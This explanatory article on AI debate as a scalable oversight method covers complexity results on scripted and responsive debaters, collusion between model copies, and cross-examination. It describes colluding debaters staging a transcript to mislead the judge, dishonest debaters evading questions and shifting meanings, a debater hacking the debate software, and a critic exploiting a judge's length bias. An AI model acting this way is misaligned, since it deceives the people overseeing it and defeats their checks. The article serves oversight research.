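# Does AI debate still reveal the truth when the debaters are scripted or coordinated?

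## What an AI debate is and how debaters can fail to oppose each other

AI debate is a method for supervising AI in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who decides which is right. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model, and usually knows less about the question than either debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when language models were still too weak to test it properly. Researchers have since run debates between people and between language models, with mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that human judges became more accurate after reading a debate, while weaker AI judges in most settings did not.

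Researchers hope that each debater in an AI debate will expose the other's errors. To do that, each debater must respond to what the other said and try to defeat it. Either condition can fail on its own. A debater may deliver a speech scripted before the debate began, or two apparent rivals may be working together.

### The problem and the game

A common way to train AI assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot, the training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael of New York University asked, "How do you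 supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

AI debate uses an idea from games. A novice at Go cannot tell whether a master's move is the best one available, but can watch two masters play the position out and count the score at the end. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language account of the proposal, uses the more familiar comparison of expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

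The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

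The judge needs an instruction for step 4, such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The debaters may agree in step 2, so the rules don't force either of them to lie. Most later experiments remove this option by assigning one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. The terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" refer to these roles. Irving and colleagues meant the game mainly for training. A user of the finished model can ask a question and stop at step 2.

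In their example, two debaters answer a judge's question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. The judge can't easily assess that answer alone, because a better destination might exist. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement could change the judge's mind.

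Each useful line here depends on the line before it. If Bob had opened with Hawaii, Alice's remark about passports would have been worthless, since an American needs no passport to go there. Irving and colleagues argue that if Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, her original choice.

That strictness is what keeps a debate short. The full case for a destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to show to anyone. Two strong debaters follow a single path through it, each picking the reply that hurts the other most, and the judge treats the path as evidence about the tree. (The mathematical results on how much a limited judge can learn this way depend on the same back-and-forth.)

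Whether debate reveals the truth then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. But the greater difficulty of lying helps only if someone in the debate is able and willing to refute the lie.

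### Able and willing

Debaters can also fail to oppose each other simply because one lacks the ability. Irving and colleagues worried that a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, which is one reason to have copies of a single model play both parts. They also described a training cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to point out lies, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. More recently, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports the general worry with evidence from code and logic problems. A critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

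A debater's willingness to oppose the other side depends on its goal. Saying that an AI system "wants" its opponent to lose means that training or instructions have made it tend to pick messages that lower the opponent's chance of winning.

The zero-sum rule exists to produce that tendency. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but thought this made matters worse. Nobody can give the judge a working definition of honesty in advance, so two debaters with a shared reward could collude and tell lies that are consistent with each other. Under zero-sum rewards, no verdict benefits both debaters, so they have no reason to collude. This argument depends on the rewards staying zero-sum. Irving and colleagues concede in the same paper that a debater capable enough to break into the software that runs the debate could arrange for both sides to win forever.

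Opposed incentives do not guarantee a good verdict either. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Google model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions. The solver's reward was its share *r* of the judge's votes and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so their interests were exactly opposed. Yet in early runs without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the AI judge favoured length and not only good objections. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, and debate training then led to less exploitation of the judge than training a solver alone.

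### Scripts and plans

A debater is responsive if its messages depend on what the opponent has said, and scripted if they stay the same whatever the opponent says. A responsive debater can still prepare everything in advance. Suppose Alice decides before the debate to raise the passport if her opponent says Bali and the price of the flight if he says Hawaii. She is fully responsive, because her argument depends on his answer. A trained language model is responsive in much the same way. Its weights do not change during the debate, but its reply depends on the transcript it reads.

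A complete conditional plan is much longer than a script. Suppose Bob has ten possible remarks at each of three turns, and Alice replies after each turn. A script for Alice contains three messages, while a complete conditional plan needs 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies, one for every sequence of remarks she might have heard. With *b* possible remarks and *n* turns, the plan needs *b* + *b*² + … + *bⁿ* replies.

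Fixing part of a debate in advance can also help the judge. The only experiment that Irving and colleagues reported used handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time when the dishonest debater could switch from one wrong digit to another during the game, and 88.9% of the time when the dishonest debater had to name its false digit at the start. In both versions the debaters could choose pixels in response to each other, so the only difference was whether the false claim was fixed. This is a toy result from 2018, but it is a reason to ask which parts of a debate a script fixes, and for which debater.

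Crossing the two ingredients gives four kinds of debate:

| | Opposed: each debater wants the other to lose | Colluding: the debaters share an aim that costs the judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsive** | Alice raises the passport, and Bob answers with the two-week service. | Alice raises the passport, and Bob answers with a feeble excuse, because both want the judge to pick Alaska. |
| **Scripted** | Alice and Bob read out speeches that they wrote separately, one for Alaska and one for Bali. | Alice and Bob read out two speeches that one travel agent wrote to sell Alaska. |

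A judge who has only the transcript may be unable to tell which cell produced it. Bob's weak excuse could mean that he is holding something back or that he has nothing better. The bottom right cell is a staged debate, in which one author controls both sides and can write flawless rebuttals because they know both speeches in advance. The transcript will look as if the speakers are responding to each other, even though neither could have said anything else.

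### How rivals end up on the same side

Debaters can coordinate by agreeing on a plan before the debate or by exchanging messages during it, perhaps inside their public arguments in a form the judge overlooks. They can also coordinate without a plan or messages if they want the same thing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly distinguishes explicit collusion, through direct messages or central control, from tacit collusion, through observation and imitation. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), AI systems may collude merely because their interests are complementary, and the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for agents that communicate very differently from people.

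Common interest is a particular concern in debate because the debaters are usually two copies of one model. If one copy has some aim besides winning, the other probably has it too.

Debaters can also stop opposing each other without sharing an aim. Language models are prone to sycophancy, or excessive agreement, and *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied its effects when models talk to each other. The study measured how often groups that began in disagreement, with at least one member right, failed to agree on the right answer by the end. On common-sense questions, two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B failed 86% of the time, and three copies failed 49% of the time. These figures overstate how often models gave in, because they include groups that still disagreed at the end. The models also had no judge to persuade and no side to defend.

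Assigning each debater a side reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, as debaters. They reasoned that models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted its assigned answer.

Debaters coordinate when they follow a joint plan, whether or not it harms the judge. *Collusion* is coordination towards a shared end at the expense of the judge's accuracy. Overly agreeable models are not colluding by this definition, and coordinated debaters need not be either. The distinction has some practical support. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a test of AI advisers that work through their disagreements step by step and bring the judge a consensus. This beat debate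 by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger judges. The breakdown by judge strength comes from a single pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so it shows that cooperation can help but is weak evidence for preferring it.

### Measuring what the judge gains

Saying that a judge lost something requires a baseline, usually consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a worst case of training on human feedback. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which has an even chance of being correct, and the judge may ask questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) added double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both. Double consultancy is the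 bottom left cell of the table, scripted but opposed. Another baseline is to let the judge answer with no help.

The *truth-revealing advantage* of a debate is then

accuracy of the judge with debate − accuracy of the judge with a stated comparison.

In experiments by Michael and colleagues, where people filled every role, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. We can't credit all of this 10-percentage-point gap to refutation, because a judge in consultancy hears neither a rebuttal of the consultant nor a case for the other answer, and either lack could explain the gap. In double consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer but the consultants don't respond to each other, so comparing debate with double consultancy is a better way to measure the effect of refutation.

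Whether debate appears to work can depend on the baseline. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate between language models beat consultancy across their tasks. Compared with judges who answered alone, debate had an advantage mainly when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and results on other tasks were mixed. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, its accuracy fell from 85.3% before the debate to 79.0% after it, although a drop of that size could be chance (*p* = .068). Their human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

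Speaking order also matters to these comparisons because it determines how much debaters can respond to each other. In a simultaneous round, neither debater sees the other's current message, though both may reply to earlier rounds. A debate with only one simultaneous round is therefore effectively double consultancy. In a sequential round, the second speaker sees what the first has just said, so if there is only one round, only the second speaker can reply. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders over three rounds. Carro and colleagues still chose simultaneous rounds, citing earlier evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

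Scripts and collusion threaten debate's advantage in different ways. When real rivals give fixed speeches, the judge still hears a case for each answer, but nobody tests those cases. Colluding debaters can pretend to test each other's cases, which can leave the judge worse off than with no debate. When a debate departs from the 2018 rules, we should therefore ask which part is missing and what the judge loses without it.

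## The counting game: why the critic must see what it is answering

Computational complexity theory sorts questions by the time or memory an algorithm needs to answer them. It lets us remove one ingredient of debate at a time, such as the debaters' responses to each other or the competition between them, and work out exactly which questions the judge can still settle. This analysis assumes that the debaters can compute anything and never miss a winning move, while the judge is an ordinary algorithm with limited time.

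### What a limited judge can check

Three classes of yes-or-no question matter here. P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Whether 200 exams fit into ten days without a clash is an NP question, because anyone can check a finished timetable quickly, even if finding one is hard. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether a given total is the exact number of primes with up to a hundred digits. A program could test the numbers one by one and store only a running count, but it would never finish in practice.

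Every question in P is also in NP, and every question in NP is also in PSPACE. Most theorists believe the three classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and considered what it could decide with help. Alone, *H* answers questions in P. If one AI system supplies a proof and *H* checks it, the pair can handle NP. Now let Alice make a statement *x* and Bob reply with *y*. The answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when

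there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H* accepts (*q*, *x*, *y*).

Questions of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with P at the bottom and NP at the first level. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", so a debate with a fixed number *n* of alternating turns reaches level *n*. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches all of PSPACE. The proof is only a few lines long because a textbook description of PSPACE has this same alternating form.

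The order of the phrases in these formulas determines who responds to whom. "For every number there is a larger number" is true because Bob can add one to whatever number Alice names. "There is a number larger than every number" is false because Bob would have to name his number before hearing Alice's. In a debate, a responsive Bob can defeat a false claim if each speech Alice might make has a reply that exposes it, but a scripted Bob needs a single speech that exposes all of them.

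### Counting the primes below 1,024

Irving and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a debate about how many primes lie below some limit. For a limit of 1,024, which keeps the arithmetic small, the true count is 172. Suppose Alice claims 173.

The judge asks Alice to split her total into a count for 0–511 and a count for 512–1,023, and checks that the two add up to 173. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Bob names a half with a false count, and Alice has to split that half the same way. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten halvings leave a single number. By then Alice has claimed either that this number is prime or that it isn't, and the judge checks her claim.

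Alice does best to give a false count for only one half at each step, because if both were false, Bob could pick either. If she hides her extra prime at 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13, the debate runs as follows.

| Halving | Half that Bob names | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–511 | 98 | 97 |
| 2 | 0–255 | 55 | 54 |
| 3 | 0–127 | 32 | 31 |
| 4 | 64–127 | 14 | 13 |
| 5 | 64–95 | 7 | 6 |
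| 6 | 80–95 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 88–95 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 88–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 90–91 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge finds that 91 is not prime, and Bob wins. A responsive Bob wins against every false total, because two true counts cannot add up to a false one. After each halving, at least one half's count is false, and Bob can name that half. If Alice's total is true, she can give true counts at every halving, and Bob has no false count to name. The judge does ten additions and one primality test. For numbers with up to *n* binary digits, the debate takes *n* halvings, while the best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. At 60 binary digits, that is 60 halvings compared with about a billion steps.

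If Bob follows a script, he settles on ten choices of "lower" or "upper" before the debate and sticks to them whatever Alice says. Ten such choices pick out one number between 0 and 1,023, so he is in effect asking the judge to test a number he chose in advance. If he chose at random and kept the choice secret, he has a one-half chance of following Alice's lie at each halving, and a 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, chance of following it to the end. He would need about 710 debates, each with a new script, for an even chance of catching her at least once. With 60 binary digits, his chance in any one debate is below one in 10¹⁸.

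If Alice knows the script, Bob has no chance of exposing a false total. At the first halving, she puts the false count in the half he is going to ignore. Every count she gives after that is true, so the judge confirms her final claim, which is about a single number, and accepts the false total. The transcript shows ten challenges and ten good answers, and a reader could easily think the critic had searched hard and found nothing.

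### What Alice can prepare in advance

Unlike Bob, an honest Alice could prepare all her answers before the debate, because the true counts do not depend on what he does. She could make a table with the count for every range that the halvings can produce. It would have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 entries, and she could answer every challenge by looking up the right ones. She would still be responsive, because Bob's choices determine which entries she reads out.

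A real script, with ten splits in a fixed order, would not work for her even though she is honest. Bob only has to name a half that the script does not cover, and her next message will be about the wrong range.

Alice has to respond because the transcript is too short for her to give the judge the whole table. The table roughly doubles with each extra binary digit, and at 60 digits it has more than 2 × 10¹⁸ entries, far more than the judge can read. The transcript has room for only one path through the table, and somebody has to choose that path after seeing what she claims.

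If the transcript is long enough to include the table, Alice doesn't need to reply to Bob, but Bob must still see the claims he is criticising. If he never looked at the table, he could point to a false entry only by luck, and the judge would have to check every entry without him.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log *s* + 3 bits. Bob, the critic, uses log *s* bits to name one gate, and three more show the judge that gate's two inputs and its output. For a million gates, the total is about 23 bits. The paper also proves that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that gives the algorithm a fixed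 hint for each input length. The judge can read this little only if Bob has read the claims and knows where to point.

### Debaters who cannot hear each other

The counting game is only one protocol, and a cleverer one might manage with debaters who hear less. General theorems limit how much less. For a judge who works in polynomial time and tosses no coins, they give these results:

| Who hears whom | Questions the judge can settle |
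|---|---|
| Each debater hears everything | PSPACE |
| Bob hears everything, and Alice hears only what he makes public | PSPACE |
| Bob hears everything, and Alice hears nothing | Second level of the hierarchy |
| Neither hears the other | S2P, a class inside the second level |

The two middle rows come from Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, in *The Complexity of Debate Checking*. They studied debates in which the critic can hide messages from the claimant, and compared the claimant to a deaf debater who learns only what the opponent writes on a board. Both results follow from the fact that Alice cannot react to a message she never receives, so we can move all of Bob's hidden messages to the end of the debate without changing the outcome. If the rules make Bob publish some messages, the public ones still alternate with Alice's, and the judge can still decide every problem in PSPACE. If he hides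 everything, a debate of any number of turns becomes one long speech by Alice followed by one long reply from Bob, which is the formula for the second level.

The same result holds with the roles exchanged and "yes" and "no" swapped, when Bob hears nothing and Alice hears everything. So if either debater is scripted, the judge can no longer reach any level above the second, provided that the levels really are different.

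Canetti, and independently Russell and Sundaram, defined S2P in the mid-1990s to describe rivals who both speak without hearing each other. The name stands for *symmetric alternation*. A type of question belongs to S2P if some polynomial-time judge *H* meets two conditions:

- when the answer is yes, there is a speech *x* for Alice such that *H* accepts whatever speech *y* Bob gives;
- when the answer is no, there is a speech *y* for Bob such that *H* rejects whatever speech *x* Alice gives.

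Both speeches must be of polynomial length. We can picture a grid with a row for each speech Alice might give, a column for each of Bob's, and the judge's verdict in each cell. If the answer is yes, some row contains only acceptances, and if it is no, some column contains only rejections. This is the theoretical counterpart of double consultancy, and it works only where the honest side has one speech that beats every possible speech from the other side.

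Such speeches exist for many questions. If every "yes" has a short proof, Alice can read it out, and if every "no" has one, Bob can. S2P therefore contains NP and also coNP, the class in which "no" answers have short proofs.

It does not go much further. Cai proved in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP* that a randomised algorithm can answer any S2P question without error, in polynomial time on average, if it can consult a device that answers NP questions instantly. A judge with that device and a coin would not need either debater. Toda's theorem shows that instant answers to counting questions would be enough to settle every level of the polynomial hierarchy, so if scripted rivals could settle all counting questions, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most theorists think unlikely. This argument applies to counting problems in general and does not rule out a special method for primes,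 but it suggests that Bob's failure in the counting game had little to do with the choice of protocol.

Secret random scripts barely change how hard a question the debate can settle, either. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* is about games whose payoff grid is too large to write down, but where a short program can compute any cell. A judge's verdicts on pairs of speeches form such a grid. The value of the game is how often Alice wins when both players randomise over their speeches as well as possible. According to the paper, estimating that value to within a fixed margin is as hard as the hardest questions in a slight variant of S2P, and no harder. Calculating it exactly is much harder, but a judge could use the exact value only by detecting minute differences in how often Alice wins.

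### Two voices, one author

When debaters collude, the judge can learn very little, even if each debater hears everything the other says. In the counting game, a Bob who wants Alice to win finds the false half and then names the true one. The judge accepts 173, just as when Alice knew Bob's script. The PSPACE theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that Bob chooses the reply that hurts Alice most.

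A judge who suspects collusion can still require the transcript to prove its conclusion. If the judge follows fixed rules and uses no randomness, the colluders can predict every question and stage the whole debate. The transcript is then in effect a single document. The judge can trust a "yes" only if every true claim has a document that passes the judge's test and no false claim does, which is the definition of NP. Extra turns and rebuttals don't let the judge verify claims outside NP.

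Colluding debaters can still be useful for claims in NP, which have short proofs the judge can check. If they present a timetable, the judge can confirm that it has no clashes, whoever wrote it. But they can't give the judge a reason to believe that no such timetable exists, unless that fact also has a short proof. Since S2P contains NP, an idealised judge that uses no randomness does at least as well with two rivals who can't hear each other as with two colluders who can.

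### A judge who tosses coins

A well-known theorem in computer science seems to make the second debater unnecessary. Around 1990, Shamir, building on work by Lund, Karloff, Fortnow and Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP stands for interactive proof, in which a single untrusted prover answers questions from a polynomial-time judge. If the judge may ask random questions, the prover can convince the judge of any true PSPACE statement and will almost never succeed with a false one.

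When Bob picks a half at random in the counting game, he has only a one-half chance of landing on the lie. The method behind IP = PSPACE spreads the lie out, so almost any random question lands on it.

To do this, the judge rewrites the question's logic as arithmetic. "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). These formulas agree with ordinary logic when *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers, such as 2 or 417,206. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some large prime *p*, wrapping around at *p*.

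The prover now sends a polynomial instead of a count for each half. The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are the two counts, and the judge checks that they add up to the claimed total. The judge then picks a random number *r* from the field, and the prover must defend the polynomial's value at *r*. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. A false polynomial is therefore wrong at all but at most *d* of the *p* points, so a random *r* hits a wrong value with probability at least 1 − *d*/*p*, compared with one-half for Bob. With ten rounds, degree 3 and *p* = 1,000,003, a false claim goes undetected with probability at most 30/1,000,003, or about 0.00003.

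The random questions can even come from a debater. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2012), in *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates*, report a result by Condon and colleagues that a judge can settle every PSPACE question by tossing a small number of coins and reading only a fixed number of bits of the debate, even if the critic chooses every message at random. Such a critic doesn't respond to the claimant, so the result is an exception to the lesson of the counting game. It depends on the same kind of algebra, and on the claimant not seeing the random messages in advance.

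The exception covers only questions that we can turn into polynomials. To do so, we have to write the steps of the judge's test as a formula and evaluate it at points like 417,206 that mean neither yes nor no. We can do this with a primality test, which is a known series of logical steps, but not with a person's judgment. Someone can tell us whether a paragraph is misleading, but nobody has a formula for how they decide, and we can't meaningfully ask for their opinion at a point in a finite field that corresponds to no paragraph.

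Complexity theorists model this situation with an oracle, a black box that answers questions and reveals nothing about how it works. A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. If we choose the oracle at random then, with probability one, a single prover falls short of what PSPACE algorithms can do with that oracle. The debate theorem does relativise. *H* can consult the oracle before giving its verdict, and "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*" means the same as before. (So does the stronger theorem that debate reaches a larger class, NEXP, when a debater can question separate copies of the opponent.)

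When a question depends on human judgement, a responsive opponent does something that random questions are not known to do. This is a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and somebody may find another way to use a single prover. For wholly formal questions, such as whether a program meets a mathematical specification, the algebraic method remains available. The oracle model has also produced encouraging results for debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats human judgement as an oracle that can assess each step of an AI system's computation. It reports that a suitable debate between two competing systems needs only a constant number of human judgements, however long the computation is.

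### When a debater slips or the judge errs

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", partly because the theorems assume optimal play. Suppose Bob listens carefully and wants to win, but names the right half only 95% of the time. Over ten halvings, he catches Alice's lie with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Over 60 halvings, his chance falls to about 5%. If he is right 99% of the time at each step, his chance over 60 halvings is still only about 55%.

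The PSPACE result therefore means that the judge can trust the answer if the model plays optimally, not that the judge can verify it, as *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains. Anyone who wants to rely on debate has to show separately that the model plays optimally. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four claims that a developer would have to defend, including that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the game and that a system at such an equilibrium makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases. Neither of these claims follows from the theorem. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would at least be trying to be honest, but described that hope as "far from a solid argument".

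The theorems also assume that the judge's final check is sound. In the example where Alice claims a false total of 173, a judge who thinks 91 is prime, as many people do, will side with her even if Bob plays perfectly and leads the judge to 91. This judge may be right about each of the other 1,023 numbers, but high average accuracy doesn't help, because Alice chooses where to put the lie.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, relaxes several of these assumptions. Its simplest protocol applies the halving idea to a computer program. One debater states what the program's memory contains halfway through its run, and the critic chooses which half to examine next, so the critic's choices still depend on the claims. In the full model, human judgements may be noisy, and the judge makes only a constant number of them. For a problem that takes *T*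 steps to solve, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, and is still significantly more likely to win against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

That work leaves two problems open. One is systematic bias in human judgement, of which the judge's mistake about 91 is a small example. The other is the *obfuscated argument*, in which a debater makes a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. In the counting game, Bob can always work out which half is false. With an obfuscated argument, he may be unable to tell which half to open, even if he hears every word, wants to win and knows the conclusion is wrong. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, regards all existing debate protocols, including this one, as "insufficient in at least some way".

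## Cross-examination: when prepared answers help the judge

In the complexity theorems, Alice has to defend any step Bob says is flawed, but people arguing in ordinary prose don't have to do this. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people who understood a question well, with less knowledgeable people as judges. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) reported in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that dishonest debaters could often avoid answering for their mistakes.

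### Evasion in live debates

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the trapped air weighs almost nothing.)

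At first the debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to have online workers judge the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a single debate.

A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what "varying" meant, then added a new question to regain control of the discussion. Although the debaters were free to respond to each other, they often just repeated slightly different versions of their most persuasive point, much as scripted debaters would.

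A more attentive judge would not solve this problem. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes described a layperson listening to two physicists who each accuse the other of a mistake. Only the physicists can tell which alleged mistake to pursue, so the rules of the debate need to draw on what they know.

The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, but did not report reaching this target. They wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, and they thought they could find failures faster by playing the game themselves than by collecting statistics. Their findings are therefore good evidence that these tricks exist, but not of how often the tricks succeed.

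By the end of 2019 the team had settled on a stricter format:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections.
4. The next round is about a single challenged objection.
5. When the debaters reach a set number of rounds, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides the whole debate on the last round.

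The debaters write simultaneously because dishonest debaters had been winning by framing the problem first. They would break it down in a misleading way and then make individually true claims about each part.

Someone must also choose which objection to pursue. The team cautiously gave this choice to the dishonest debater. Barnes later described another rule to Filan, under which whoever chooses takes a small penalty. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can recover the penalty by reaching it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps taking penalties without finding a mistake.

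### Questioning an earlier copy

The stricter format made ambiguity a bigger problem. The judge saw only a small piece of the argument in each round, so a debater could change the meaning of a word between rounds. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the primes up to 20. A simpler version uses the four primes up to 10, which are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose Alice claims there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10.

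| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Are there two primes in that range? | Can we add the two counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 is in both ranges |
| No | No, only 7 | Yes |

Alice's argument fails on either reading. But if Bob attacks the count of two, she can say that she meant to include 5, and if he attacks the addition, she can say that she meant to leave it out. Here Bob could just ask her which she meant, but a real argument may have more ambiguous terms than the debate has room to define. In the physics debates, one dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending one claim and the ice plus its air bubble when defending another.

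Cross-examination lets Bob question Alice as she was when she wrote the claim:

1. Alice writes her argument, and the system saves a copy of her at that moment. With a language model, this only means running the model again without the later messages.
2. Bob asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. This happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time.
3. The copy answers without knowing which part of the argument Bob will attack.
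4. If the copy says yes, Bob attacks the addition. If it says no, he attacks the count of two.
5. If Alice later changes her meaning, Bob shows the judge what the copy said.

Alice could try to escape by having her copies answer at random. The rules therefore let Bob ask the same question about ten times and choose which answers to show. If each copy is equally likely to say yes or no, he has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one of each in ten tries, and can show the judge the contradiction.

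If Alice fixes every detail in advance, Bob can find out what she fixed and go straight to the flaw, but if she doesn't, her copies contradict each other. Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down every claim they might need before the debate began. That proved hopeless because a debate can go in too many directions, which is also why a complete conditional plan is so much longer than a script. Questioning copies also commits Alice to her claims, but she only has to spell out the details Bob asks about.

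In the counting game, a script made Bob useless as a critic. But a script for a dishonest Alice helps the judge, as long as Bob can read it before choosing his attack. Similarly, in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater won more often when the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start.

Alice might still evade cross-examination by answering vaguely. Barnes and colleagues hoped that a debater who would not say whether a claim was true could no longer rely on it, because the opponent could show the judge the refusal. They admitted that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method. They wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but gave no measurements.

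Nobody can copy a person, so the team designed substitutes to use in human debates. In one, each debater has a partner who waits outside. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her story, Alice's partner comes in, sees only the earlier part of the debate and answers the question Alice answered. Bob's partner then reads both answers, and Bob's side wins if he or she correctly guesses which one came from Alice's partner. The team had not tested this game.

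Cross-examination may also be hard to use in training. Bob can choose the right attack because he is a copy of the same model and can predict what Alice's copies will say. Alice therefore does best if Bob cannot predict her copies but they can predict each other, even though all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but cannot confer in secret. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle down. (Two copies of one model may also share a goal, which is a separate danger.)

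### Agreeing beforehand and talking afterwards

Complexity theorists studied separate questioning long before AI debate. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs, in which a judge questions two or more provers who all try to convince it of the same claim. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand but may not communicate once the questioning starts. Police follow a similar rule when they interview two suspects in separate rooms.

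A map-colouring example shows why the rule allows one kind of coordination and forbids the other. Suppose a map has 2⁶⁰ regions, and a short program can check whether any two of them share a border. Alice claims that we can colour the map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. A full colouring would have more than 10¹⁸ entries, too many for the judge to read.

Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of a region and a second copy for the colour of its neighbour. Each copy hears only the number of its own region, so its answer can depend on nothing else. The answers the copies would give therefore form one fixed colouring. If Alice's claim is false, this colouring must give two neighbouring regions the same colour. Bob asks about those two regions, and the judge compares the answers. If her claim is true, she can choose a valid colouring before the debate, and Bob can't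 find two neighbours with the same colour.

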